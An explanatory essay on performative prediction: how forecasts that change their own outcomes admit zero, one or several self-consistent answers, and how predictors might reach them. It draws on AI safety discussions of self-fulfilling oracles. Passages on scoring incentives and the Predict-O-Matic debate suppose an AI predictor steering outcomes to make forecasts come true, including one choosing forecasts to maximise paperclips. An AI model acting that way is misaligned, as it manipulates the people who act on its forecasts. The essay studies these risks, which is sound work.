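# How a predictor answers questions whose answer depends on its own forecast

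## When does a question depend on the forecaster's own answer, and how many answers then fit?

A forecast sometimes changes the event it predicts. A navigation app that names the fastest road can fill that road with cars. If a bank's model rates a customer as likely to default, the bank may charge that customer more interest, which makes default more likely. A weather forecast, by contrast, doesn't affect whether it rains. The navigation and bank examples come from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues. Researchers call forecasts that influence their own outcomes performative, and a branch of machine learning called performative prediction has studied them since 2020.

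A predictor is a trained system that answers questions with probabilities or predicted text. Suppose an investment firm asks a predictor how likely a stock index is to end next month higher, and publishes the number. Traders who see a high number buy, and their buying pushes the index up. So the chance of a rise depends partly on the number and partly on things the number doesn't affect, such as company profits and interest rates.

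The firm then asks what will be in next month's market report, which the same predictor will write. Profits and interest rates no longer constrain the outcome, because the outcome is text that the predictor produces. If it forecasts a gloomy report and then writes one, the forecast is correct, even if the index rises sharply that month.

Neither question has a fixed answer before the predictor gives one. How many answers fit depends on how much the rest of the world contributes to the outcome, which differs between the two questions. A market forecast may have one answer that fits, several, or none, while any answer fits the question about the report.

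### What makes an answer right

Suppose the question has two outcomes, yes and no, and the predictor releases a probability p of yes. The response function f gives the true probability of yes after the release, f(p). For the stock index, suppose f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p, so each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to the chance of a rise. A forecast of 0.50 then produces a true chance of 0.57. If the predictor changes its forecast to 0.57, it is still wrong, because the traders respond to the new number and the chance becomes 0.591. This is the self-reference regress. To predict the market, the predictor must predict the traders, who respond to the forecast, so it needs its own forecast before it can make it.

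Here a forecast of 0.60 ends the regress, because 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.60. A forecast p is self-consistent if it is still accurate after its own effect, so that f(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of f.

The response function f must measure only the effect of releasing the forecast, because high forecasts and rising markets could go together simply because good news produces both. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, therefore define a correct forecast as one that equals the distribution of outcomes under an intervention that sets the forecast to that value. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) treats released forecasts the same way, and argues that ambiguity arises only when the scaffold, meaning the ordinary code around the predictor, has to choose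 which forecast to deploy. The model's beliefs are unambiguous, since a causal model has a single answer about what would follow the release of each candidate forecast.

Training a predictor also requires a scoring rule, which gives a forecast a number based on the outcome, with higher numbers being better. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is q gets the best expected score by reporting q, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The quadratic score, also called the Brier score, is −(p − y)², where p is the reported probability of yes and y is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, exaggerating to 0.9 lowers the expected quadratic score from −0.21 to −0.25 and the expected logarithmic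 score from −0.61 to −0.76. The logarithmic score matters most for language models because their usual training loss, cross-entropy, is that score with its sign flipped, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

All of this assumes that the forecast can't affect the outcome. Boeken and colleagues trace an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. When it fails, a forecaster can improve its score either by bringing the forecast closer to the truth, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call learning in *Performative Prediction*, or by making the outcome easier to forecast, which they call steering.

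The distinction shows up in the gradient, which is the direction in which training changes a model's parameters to improve its score. With the quadratic score, the expected score of releasing p is

−[f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p²].

If f(p) is treated as a fixed number, the slope of this expression in p is 2(f(p) − p), which pushes the forecast towards the truth and is zero exactly at the self-consistent answers. If f(p) varies with p, the slope has a second term, f′(p)(2p − 1), where f′ is the slope of f. This term gives the model credit for having changed the outcome. A stop-gradient is a training rule that removes the second term by treating the outcome as given. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, observe that the stop-gradient is a notational convention borrowed from machine-learning software, since no actual function equals its input and also has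 zero slope everywhere. They add that a model could come to work this way without anyone writing the rule down, for instance by learning from historical data, where its outputs can't change what already happened.

### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. A newspaper's AI predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the paper prints the probability p, the true probability of a run becomes

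f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 and at no other value, so those three forecasts are self-consistent. Everywhere else the paper would be wrong by some amount:

| Forecast printed, p | True probability afterwards, f(p) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.081 | +0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 | −0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 | −0.024 |
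| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.718 | +0.018 |
| 0.8 | 0.821 | +0.021 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

A newspaper that prints the probability of a bank failing is equally accurate whether it prints 0.1 or 0.9, because depositors react to the number. If it prints 0.1, most of them stay calm and the bank probably survives. If it prints 0.9, they queue to withdraw their money.

The slope of f at each answer gives the effect of a small slip in the forecast. Differentiating the product leaves three terms, two of which vanish at each self-consistent answer, so the arithmetic is short:

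- at 0.1, the slope is 1 − 1.5 × (−0.5)(−0.8) = 0.4
- at 0.6, it is 1 − 1.5 × (0.5)(−0.3) = 1.225
- at 0.9, it is 1 − 1.5 × (0.8)(0.3) = 0.64

Suppose the paper means to print 0.1 but prints 0.11. The true probability becomes about 0.104. If tomorrow's edition corrects the forecast to 0.104, the remaining error shrinks again by roughly the same factor, and the forecast settles back to 0.1. Around 0.9 the errors shrink too, more slowly. Around 0.6 they grow. A forecast of 0.61 makes the truth 0.612, printing 0.612 makes it 0.615, and after twenty such corrections the forecast has reached about 0.86 and is still climbing towards 0.9. A slip the other way, to 0.59, ends at 0.1. (The paper calls f monotonic. Strictly, it dips very slightly between 0 and about 0.007, where its slope starts at −0.035, and nothing in the example hangs on that.)

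This makes 0.6 unstable, but a newspaper that printed exactly 0.6 would still be right. The instability matters only when some process revises the forecast, and how a predictor might reach any of these answers is a separate question.

Symmetric proper scoring rules favour neither of the other two answers, 0.1 and 0.9. A rule is symmetric if swapping the labels "yes" and "no", and swapping the forecast to match, leaves the score unchanged. The quadratic and logarithmic scores are both symmetric. Under any such rule, accurate forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected score, whether the bank is likely to survive or fail, because each gives one outcome a probability of 90 per cent and that outcome happens 90 per cent of the time. For both forecasts, the expected quadratic score is −0.09 and the expected logarithmic score is about −0.325.

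The exact tie between the lower and upper answers depends on the numbers. If the upper answer were 0.85, its quadratic score would be −0.1275, and 0.1 would score better. It would do so because a run is easier to predict when its chance is 10 per cent than when it is 85 per cent, not because the forecast of 0.1 was more accurate. The middle answer, 0.6, is also perfectly accurate but scores only −0.24, because an event with a 60 per cent chance is hard for any forecaster to predict. Whether a predictor should pay attention to these differences is a question about maximising scores, not accuracy, because all three answers are equally accurate in the sense that f(p) = p.

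Oesterheld and colleagues use self-consistency as their standard of honesty because a reader couldn't draw any useful conclusion from p if p could be far from f(p). They also make clear that self-consistency isn't the only thing people would want from a forecaster.

### When an answer must exist

In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described and so make itself wrong. Two papers published in 1954 addressed this problem formally. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect because nobody hears them, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can still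 come true. Both papers concluded that it is enough for the response function to be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never produces a sudden jump in the outcome.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a drawing to present the argument for forecasts that are a single number. The forecast runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom of a square, the resulting outcome runs from 0 to 1 up the side, and a diagonal joins the lower left corner to the upper right. The curve of f starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. Because f is continuous, the curve must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point f(p) = p. The drawing doesn't work for questions with more than two outcomes, where the forecast is a list of probabilities, but by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from the set of such lists into itself still leaves at least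 one list unchanged.

The drawing also explains why the bank run has an unstable answer. A smooth curve that starts above the diagonal and ends below it must cross downwards at least once, and each time it crosses back up, it must come down again. The number of crossings is therefore odd (setting aside curves that only graze the diagonal), and between any two downward crossings there is an upward one, where the slope is at least 1. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a startup founder who asks an AI how likely her company is to succeed, knowing that investors will read the answer. The self-consistent answers are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the middle one is unstable because it is the upward crossing. Heitzig says the trouble with self-consistency "is not existence but multiplicity", because whichever number the system reports, it makes a decision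 about the founder's company on grounds that her question didn't supply.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses how much the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 result would need to know. In their model, the market price depends on what suppliers expect, which depends on the published prediction and how much suppliers believe it. Every degree of belief gives a different response function and so a different correct prediction. A forecaster who misjudges their own credibility will publish the wrong number even with a perfect model of everything else. Likewise, an AI system that has learned how markets work, but not how much traders trust it, doesn't know the response function f.

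### When only one answer fits

At most one answer fits if changing the forecast by any amount changes the true probability by at most L times that amount, for some fixed L below 1. For a smooth f, this means that the slope lies between −L and L everywhere. If two different forecasts were both self-consistent, their true probabilities would differ by as much as the forecasts do, which the condition rules out. This result is the uniqueness part of Banach's fixed-point theorem, which Oesterheld and colleagues use for forecasts with any number of outcomes. The stock index, with its slope of 0.3, meets the condition and has the single answer 0.60. The bank run does not meet it, because the slope of f is above 1 for every forecast between 0.3 and about 0.77.

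Between one self-consistent answer and the next, the outcome rises by exactly as much as the forecast does, so the slope averages 1. More than one answer can therefore fit only if, over some range, raising the forecast by a point raises the outcome by at least a point. A forecast that few people read, or that most readers discount, won't have that much influence.

The direction of the influence matters as much as its strength. With two outcomes, a continuous response that only falls as the forecast rises equals the forecast at only one point, however steep it is. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Bank runs are his example of a situation with only trackers, and traffic jams his example with only hermits. Hermits fill a road they are told will be empty and avoid one they are told will be full, so a single forecast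 between those extremes comes true. With trackers, nearly any forecast may come true if it is credible enough. His own model is more complex than a single response function because people in it revise their expectations after each mistake, but the direction of the influence matters there too. He finds that in a population made up mostly of trackers, a fully believed public prediction can be correct even where no correct private one exists.

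Even if only one answer fits, it may not be stable. If f(p) = 1 − p, only 0.5 fits, but a newspaper that starts at 0.3 and corrects its forecast each day will keep alternating between 0.3 and 0.7.

### When no answer fits

Suppose a predictor must answer yes or no to whether Anna will take the train tomorrow, and Anna will hear the answer and do the opposite. She stays at home if the answer is yes and takes the train if it is no, so either answer is wrong, even if the predictor models her perfectly.

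Allowing probabilities can give the question an accurate answer, depending on how Anna reacts. If she hears p and takes the train with probability 1 − p, a forecast of 0.5 is accurate. If she instead reacts to a threshold, there is again no accurate forecast. Boeken and colleagues use a stylised Covid example in which policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half. Distancing always prevents the wave, which otherwise always comes, so a forecast of one half or less guarantees many infections and a higher one guarantees few. The actual probability of many infections jumps from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal, where it would equal the forecast. An older name for the forecaster's position is the prophet's dilemma.

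Critics of the 1954 papers have long doubted that people respond continuously. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites the view that continuous reaction functions misdescribe social life, so the theorem rarely applies. This objection is serious when a policy has a trigger, but much less so when, for example, the jumps arise only because votes come in whole numbers. Small jumps do little harm. If f is always within a hundredth of some continuous function, then some forecast is wrong by at most a hundredth. The harm depends on the size of the gap where the curve jumps across the diagonal. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a less obvious reason why a correct prediction can fail to exist. In a general model of exchange under uncertainty, even otherwise well-behaved economies may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the prediction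 draws on only a very narrow class of data.

A predictor can get around the jump by randomising, but its forecasts then pass only checks that treat nearby forecasts as nearly the same. In the Covid case, suppose a predictor announces exactly 0.5 on half of all occasions and 0.501 on the other half. The first announcement always brings a wave and the second never does, so waves arrive half the time, while the average forecast is 0.5005. The 0.5 announcements are badly wrong when checked on their own, but a check that treats 0.5 and 0.501 as practically the same number shows almost no error. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves a far more general version. For any response function, continuous or not, there are randomised predictors that pass any given finite collection of such smooth checks to within a small error, and a learner can find one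 efficiently from data.

That answers Morgenstern more fully than the 1954 papers did, since they showed only that a correct prediction exists under continuity and gave no efficient way to find one. But it also uses a weaker meaning of "correct". The Covid predictor is well calibrated by this standard, yet it gives a health minister almost no information. Perdomo shows more generally that forecasts can match outcomes under every continuous check while explaining none of the variation in them.

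### Text that the predictor will write itself

For the market report, the response curve is the diagonal itself. Let p be the predictor's probability that next month's report will be gloomy. The same system then writes the report by drawing from its own probabilities, so a gloomy report appears with probability p, and f(p) = p for every p from 0 to 1. The condition that left one answer for the stock index and three for the bank run is now satisfied by every answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how people might safely use AI systems that only predict, discusses this situation as a model predicting itself. It argues that essentially any output is then a valid prediction, which makes it very hard to guarantee anything about what the model will do.

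A question can also depend on the forecaster's own answer when nobody has asked about a future report. A language model writes text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. If the model can identify the text so far as its own, then predicting what comes next means predicting its own output.

The tools from the earlier cases don't help the predictor choose an answer here. The slope of f is 1 at every point, so correction neither shrinks nor grows a slip of 0.01, and the new answer is as accurate as the old one. With a stop-gradient, the push on the forecast is proportional to f(p) − p, which is zero for every p. Better knowledge of the economy doesn't help either, because the question is about the report, which the economy affects only through the predictor. For the stock index, knowing more about companies and traders improves the estimate of f, and therefore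 of the answer, 0.60, but for the report the predictor can know f exactly and still have no basis for choosing one answer over another.

Pure cases like this are probably rare, since somebody usually reads a report before it goes out. Suppose that an editor throws away the predictor's draft in a fraction e of months and writes the report personally, and that the editor's reports are gloomy with probability q. The response function becomes

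f(p) = (1 − e)p + eq,

which has slope 1 − e. For any e above zero the slope is below 1, Banach's theorem applies, and exactly one answer fits, namely p = q. On paper, the faintest outside influence turns the report into a question with a single right answer, and that answer is whatever the editor would write.

In practice the change may be hard to notice. Suppose the editor steps in once in a hundred months and writes a gloomy report 70 per cent of those times. A predictor that answers 0.2 instead of 0.7 makes the true probability 0.205, so its forecast is off by half a percentage point. Under the quadratic score, with the outcome taken as given, the penalty for that error is 0.000025.

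## How can a predictor work out an answer that depends on itself?

A predictor that knows the response function f exactly still needs a way to get one number from it. It could leave out its own influence, guess what it is going to say, simulate itself for a few rounds, keep revising until the answer stops changing, or solve f(p) = p directly. These procedures often give different answers to the same question, and some give answers that aren't self-consistent. We can calculate what each procedure would produce, but we can't determine by arithmetic which of them, if any, a trained network contains, because that depends on its training.

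The bank run is a good test case because it has three self-consistent answers: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The test also requires the chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing, which the function f doesn't give because it covers only printed forecasts. Suppose this chance is 0.5.

### Ignoring the influence, or guessing the forecast

The simplest procedure is to predict as if nobody will read the forecast. The newspaper's AI then prints 0.5, depositors react, and the true chance of a run becomes 0.476. The forecast is off by 2.4 percentage points, an error many readers would accept. In general, the error is as large as the effect of publishing, so this procedure works well only when few people act on the forecast.

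The procedure has no baseline when the predictor will write the text itself. For example, if the predictor doesn't write the market report, there is no report, so the question of what it would say without the predictor has no answer. The baseline has to come from another source, such as reports that human analysts wrote.

A predictor could instead treat its own forecast as another unknown. It assigns probabilities to the numbers it might print, works out f for each of them, and prints the average. If it assigns equal probability to every number from 0 to 1, the average of f is 0.4885, and printing that makes the true chance about 0.462. If it assigns probability 1/2 each to printing 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5, which isn't self-consistent even though 0.1 and 0.9 both are. It also ends up printing a number that it had given no chance of being printed.

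The distribution could come from experience. If the paper has printed forecasts close to 0.9 for years, the predictor expects to print something close to 0.9, does so, and is nearly right. Past forecasts can therefore determine which answer the predictor settles on and keeps giving. For the market report, where f(p) = p, the average of f is the average of the predictor's guesses about its own forecast. The predictor gives that average as its forecast, and the forecast is correct.

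### Simulating a few rounds

A predictor could simulate itself instead of guessing its own forecast, but the simulation can't be complete. In *Embedded Agency*, an informal survey of reasoning by systems that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note that such systems have to use models that fit inside that world. A full copy of the predictor would need to contain its own full copy, and so on, so the nesting has to stop somewhere.

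Suppose the innermost simulation uses the no-forecast baseline of 0.5. The next layer out predicts what would happen if the paper printed 0.5, and gets 0.476. The layer around that predicts what would happen if the paper printed 0.476, and gets 0.446. Each layer applies f once more. The table shows this process for baselines of 0.5 and 0.7. The higher baseline might be right if depositors took a missing forecast as a bad sign. The error is the true chance after printing minus the number printed.

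| Rounds | Forecast from a baseline of 0.5 | Error if printed | Forecast from a baseline of 0.7 | Error if printed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.024 | 0.700 | +0.018 |
| 1 | 0.476 | −0.030 | 0.718 | +0.020 |
| 2 | 0.446 | −0.036 | 0.738 | +0.021 |
| 3 | 0.410 | −0.043 | 0.759 | +0.022 |
| 5 | 0.317 | −0.054 | 0.803 | +0.021 |
| 10 | 0.116 | −0.009 | 0.880 | +0.007 |

Two predictors with the same correct model of depositors can thus print 0.116 and 0.880, because they disagree about what depositors would do if the paper printed nothing. If this baseline is anywhere below 0.6, the forecast moves towards 0.1, and if it is anywhere above 0.6, the forecast moves towards 0.9. The forecast also depends on how many rounds the predictor simulates. With a baseline of 0.5, it prints 0.410 after three rounds and 0.116 after ten.

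More simulation can make the forecast less accurate. Starting from 0.5, the error grows from 2.4 points with no simulation to 5.4 points after five rounds, and it doesn't fall below 2.4 points until the ninth. This happens because the forecasts pass 0.3 on their way from 0.5 to 0.1, and the gap between f and the diagonal is wider there than anywhere else between 0.1 and 0.6. A developer who compared depths of zero, one, two and three would conclude that self-simulation was harmful.

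Iteration works much better for the stock index, where f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p, because each round removes 70 per cent of the remaining distance to 0.60. Even from a baseline of 0, the forecasts are 0.420, 0.546 and 0.584, so after a few rounds neither the depth nor the baseline makes much difference. For the market report, each round returns the number it received, so the answer equals the baseline at every depth. If an editor replaces one report in a hundred, the baseline's effect eventually fades, but slowly. If the editor's reports are gloomy 70 per cent of the time and the predictor starts from 0.2, it needs about 230 rounds to get within five percentage points of 0.7.

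Some AI safety researchers have suggested deliberately limiting a predictor's depth. They propose a sequence of oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. Oracle 0 outputs nothing. Oracle 1 predicts what would happen if oracle 0 took its place, oracle 2 predicts what would happen if oracle 1 took its place, and so on. For the bank, oracle 1 gives 0.5, oracle 2 gives 0.476 and oracle 3 gives 0.446.

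The sequence could continue forever, but then feedback loops that are hard to trace would control which self-consistent answer it reached. The proposal therefore stops the sequence early and draws the oracle's number at random from 0 to 3, with 3 the most likely. Every oracle in the chain then has some chance of being the real one, so the predictions are about situations that can occur. Stopping early makes the forecast less accurate. When oracle 3 prints 0.446, the true chance becomes 0.410. But anyone can trace the answer back through three steps to what depositors would do without a forecast.

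### Iterating to a standstill, or solving the equation

If the predictor keeps revising its number until the number stops changing, the answer it reaches is self-consistent, though it may never reach one. Oesterheld and colleagues describe how this could happen in a system that never considers its own influence. One part of the system adjusts the forecast to match the world model, while another updates the world model to reflect the forecast. They treat the two parts as players in a game and prove that the game is in equilibrium if and only if the forecast is self-consistent. They add that ordinary training on historical data might produce such a system, if its world model happened to generalise correctly to forecasts that people act on.

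Iteration that starts close enough to a self-consistent answer converges to it if the slope of f there is between −1 and 1. This is true at 0.1 and 0.9 but not at 0.6. The predictor can reach 0.6 by iteration only if it starts there or a later step lands on it exactly.

Whether the process settles can also depend on the step size. The newspaper that alternated between 0.3 and 0.7, with f(p) = 1 − p, was taking full steps. If it moved only a quarter of the way towards f(p) each time, it would go from 0.3 to 0.4, 0.45 and 0.475, approaching 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this for small steps along the stop-gradient direction, provided that f is flat enough near the answer. No step size helps where f jumps over the diagonal, as in the Covid example, because there is no answer to approach. Small steps only keep the forecasts closer to the threshold.

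A predictor could also skip the rounds of revision and solve f(p) = p as an equation. Which answer it finds then depends on the solving method. Bisection tests the midpoint, 0.5, finds that f(0.5) is lower than 0.5, discards the upper half and converges on 0.1. Newton's method draws the tangent to f(p) − p at the current guess and moves to the point where that line reaches zero. From 0.5, it reaches 0.6 in one step. From 0.7, it goes to 0.55, then 0.598, and ends at 0.6.

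So a predictor that starts from 0.5 prints 0.1 if it iterates and 0.6 if it uses Newton's method. It can therefore print 0.6 even though 0.6 is unstable under iteration, and a user who saw only the printed number couldn't tell that it depended on the choice of numerical method.

Solving for the answer directly is practical when the answer is one number. A forecast of a page of text is a distribution over more possible pages than any computer could list, so a predictor of text would need some shortcut, which is one reason to take the cruder procedures seriously.

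### Does the predictor have to know about itself?

In October 2019 the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski posted a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, on the forum LessWrong. In the story, a company has a machine that can predict anything, and people argue about how it will behave. An intern claims that several different forecasts could each be self-fulfilling, so the machine will have to choose between them somehow. A mathematician objects that a learning algorithm may never settle on a self-fulfilling forecast and could just as well keep cycling between forecasts. Demski did not endorse any one character's view.

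Two days later, John Maxwell argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) that the machine wouldn't look for self-fulfilling forecasts by default. He wrote that learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data, and that a model can't use its forecast as an input while it is still computing that forecast. He compared looking for a self-fulfilling forecast to the work of a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued, realises that saying so will make investors sell, and searches for a column that will still be true once published. A plain predictor would make its forecast without this extra step, even if the forecast then turned out to be wrong.

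Demski replied in the comments that the machine wouldn't need its exact forecast, because it could learn to estimate it well. He also doubted that a search was necessary. Suppose somebody often asks the machine what they are going to do, and tends to do what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. Forecasts and behaviour gradually become consistent with each other without a deliberate search. If the machine learns to anticipate this process, it will predict the eventual pattern straight away, and the convergence will take place inside its own computation. Demski noted that this haphazard process gives much weaker guarantees than a real search for fixed points.

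Another commenter argued that the machine wouldn't have to simulate itself. Suppose its world model contains the crude belief that the metal box on the desk always gives whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to last a century. The answer depends on how much care they take, which depends on what the box tells them. The machine concludes from this belief that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, because people who distrust digital storage buy paper. It outputs that number, which makes both the forecast and the belief about the box true.

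A month after his first post, Maxwell presented counterexamples to it in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019). He now argued that the problem requires only a belief in some very accurate predictor, which could be any machine whose "predictions always seem to come true". Suppose that predictor A builds its forecast like a story, revising one part to fit another, and that the story includes a second machine, B, which people trust. If B forecasts X, people react and X′ happens instead. B is supposed to be accurate, so A changes B's forecast to X′, but then people react to that and X″ happens, and so on. This is the same iteration as in the bank run, although A has no concept of itself.

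In reply to a reader, Maxwell conceded that this wouldn't necessarily happen. Changing B's forecast to match the outcome repairs one part of the story but may break another, so a search that makes small improvements could get stuck. He still expected a good optimiser to reach a fixed point, since stories in which B is right are among the most plausible. Beam search, which keeps many candidate stories and drops the unlikely ones, could have the same effect by dropping every story in which B is wrong.

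Maxwell's follow-up also covers the case where a self-simulation runs out of computing power. If the predictor correctly estimates how much computing power it has, simulating an equal may use all of it, and the outermost predictor crashes. If it underestimates, it simulates a weaker version of itself, which simulates a weaker one still, until a version deep in the stack crashes. The version above that one predicts a world in which the predictor has crashed. The next version up predicts a world that has received that prediction, and each further layer brings the answer one step closer to a fixed point.

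In the bank example, the innermost crash corresponds to a newspaper with no forecast in it, so the answers follow the table. The forecast moves toward 0.1 if a missing forecast wouldn't worry depositors, and toward 0.9 if it would frighten them. The published number therefore depends on how depositors would react to a missing forecast, even though the forecast is never actually missing. Maxwell adds that no nesting is needed if people keep asking the same question and the predictor receives its previous answer each time. Two predictors that have no information about themselves but receive each other's forecasts could do the same.

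Maxwell's follow-up seems right that self-awareness isn't necessary. The regress needs a forecast somewhere in the world model that affects the outcome, an assumption that this forecast is accurate, and a procedure that enforces both. But whether the answer will be correct still depends on whose forecast it is. If A is predicting its own published number, 0.1 and 0.9 are both right, because publishing either one makes it true. If A is predicting what B will publish, A has to pick the same number as B. A could arrive at 0.1 while B, with a different baseline, publishes 0.9. If A believes that B is accurate, it can infer that B will give a self-consistent answer, but not which one.

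### Idealised systems that can answer questions about themselves

Mathematicians have also designed idealised reasoners for which the regress causes no contradiction. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts with programs that try to predict each other. If each program simulates the other, neither ever finishes. The paper therefore gives every program access to an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers questions, including ones that no ordinary program could answer. A program can use the oracle to check whether another program will return 1 with a probability greater than p, even if that other program uses the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

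Letting the oracle randomise removes the paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will return 1 with a probability above one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. This is the same problem as Anna's train journey. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always return 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would be wrong too, because the program would always return 1. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program returns 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is the only case where the oracle is allowed to randomise. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all such programs.

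If the program instead does whatever the oracle's answer indicates, a constant yes is correct, because the program then always returns 1, but a constant no or a fair coin flip would also be correct. The theorem guarantees that a suitable oracle exists, but doesn't determine which of the three answers it gives. The same problem arises in games. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, and many games have several. Fallenstein and colleagues show that players who use a reflective oracle always play an equilibrium, and that every equilibrium has an oracle that leads to it, so which equilibrium they play depends on the oracle.

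No ordinary program can serve as a reflective oracle, but a program can approach one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives strategies for players who may not know which game they are in, and proves that these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The strategies are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value, though it may never be able to detect that this has happened. The result shows that the idea is coherent, but it doesn't provide a way to get an answer by a deadline.

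Logical induction handles self-reference differently. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day. *Logical Induction* (2016) treats these probabilities as market prices and requires that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. The inductor can also assign probabilities to statements about its own prices, and over time it learns to predict those prices accurately. The hard case is a statement that is true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below 80 per cent. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) illustrates this with a friend who has a perfect brain scanner and asks how likely you think it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent.

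No fixed probability is accurate, because the response function drops from 1 to 0 at 0.8. In the market, a price clearly below 80 cents attracts buyers, since the statement is then true and pays a dollar, and a price clearly above it attracts sellers. The rules require orders to change continuously with the price, so buying and selling balance at some price extremely close to 80 cents. *Logical Induction* proves that the inductor's probabilities for such statements converge to 80 per cent. Daily prices fall just above or just below 80 cents in a pattern too irregular for any efficient trader to exploit.

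The theorem deals with statements that undermine themselves, but a statement can also support itself. If it is true exactly when its probability is above one half, probabilities of 0 and 1 are both self-consistent. The no-profit requirement favours neither, so the outcome can depend on the traders and on how the algorithm searches for prices. The search is exhaustive, which makes logical induction far too slow to run on realistic questions. But the algorithm computes self-consistent prices explicitly, so a designer could in principle add a rule for choosing among them.

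*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea of a prior over one's own output. The paper's agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each of which contains the agent and its learning process, whereas standard theories of ideal learning put the learner outside the world it learns about. An agent of this kind predicts its own actions along with everything else, so its behaviour becomes evidence about similar systems. If it finds itself cooperating in some situation, it will expect another copy of the same model to cooperate there too.

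The agent's success depends on a condition called a grain of truth, which requires it to give some probability to the universe it really inhabits. The predictor that expected to print either 0.1 or 0.9 doesn't meet this condition, because neither hypothesis describes a machine that averages the two and prints 0.5. When the condition holds, the agent's predictions converge to the truth even if the future doesn't resemble the past. The condition is hard to meet because a hypothesis rich enough to include the agent must also include the agent's beliefs about that hypothesis. Meulemans and colleagues meet it by using reflective oracles and a prior that gives simpler universes more weight.

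Their agents also choose actions for reward, so the results go beyond pure prediction. Meulemans and colleagues prove that groups of these agents approach an equilibrium in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may differ, and there may be more than one equilibrium, so the one they reach depends on their priors and their history. The researchers see these agents as a useful theoretical model for current AI agents, because those also use one network to predict both what they will observe and what they will do.

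### Forecasting by correcting past errors

All of these methods need a model of how people respond to the forecast, but defensive forecasting, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer proposed in 2005, does not. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), a tutorial on the method, describes it as a way of correcting past mistakes rather than foreseeing the future.

Perdomo uses an early version called K29. For each number it could print, K29 adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to occasions like the present one and to forecasts close to that number. A positive total means events happened more often than similar forecasts implied. K29 prints 1 if the total at 1 is zero or positive. Otherwise, it prints 0 if the total at 0 is zero or negative. In all other cases, it prints a number at which the total is zero.

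Suppose the newspaper uses K29 for one bank after another, all with the same response function, and the weights depend only on how close two forecasts are. At the first bank there are no past errors, so the total is zero everywhere and the newspaper prints 1, which makes the chance of a run 0.946. The forecast stays at 1 until a bank survives. The total is then negative everywhere, so the forecast drops to 0 and stays there until a bank suffers a run. The two errors now cancel at 0.5, halfway between the two forecasts, so the next forecast is 0.5. After that, the forecasts depend on which banks suffer runs.

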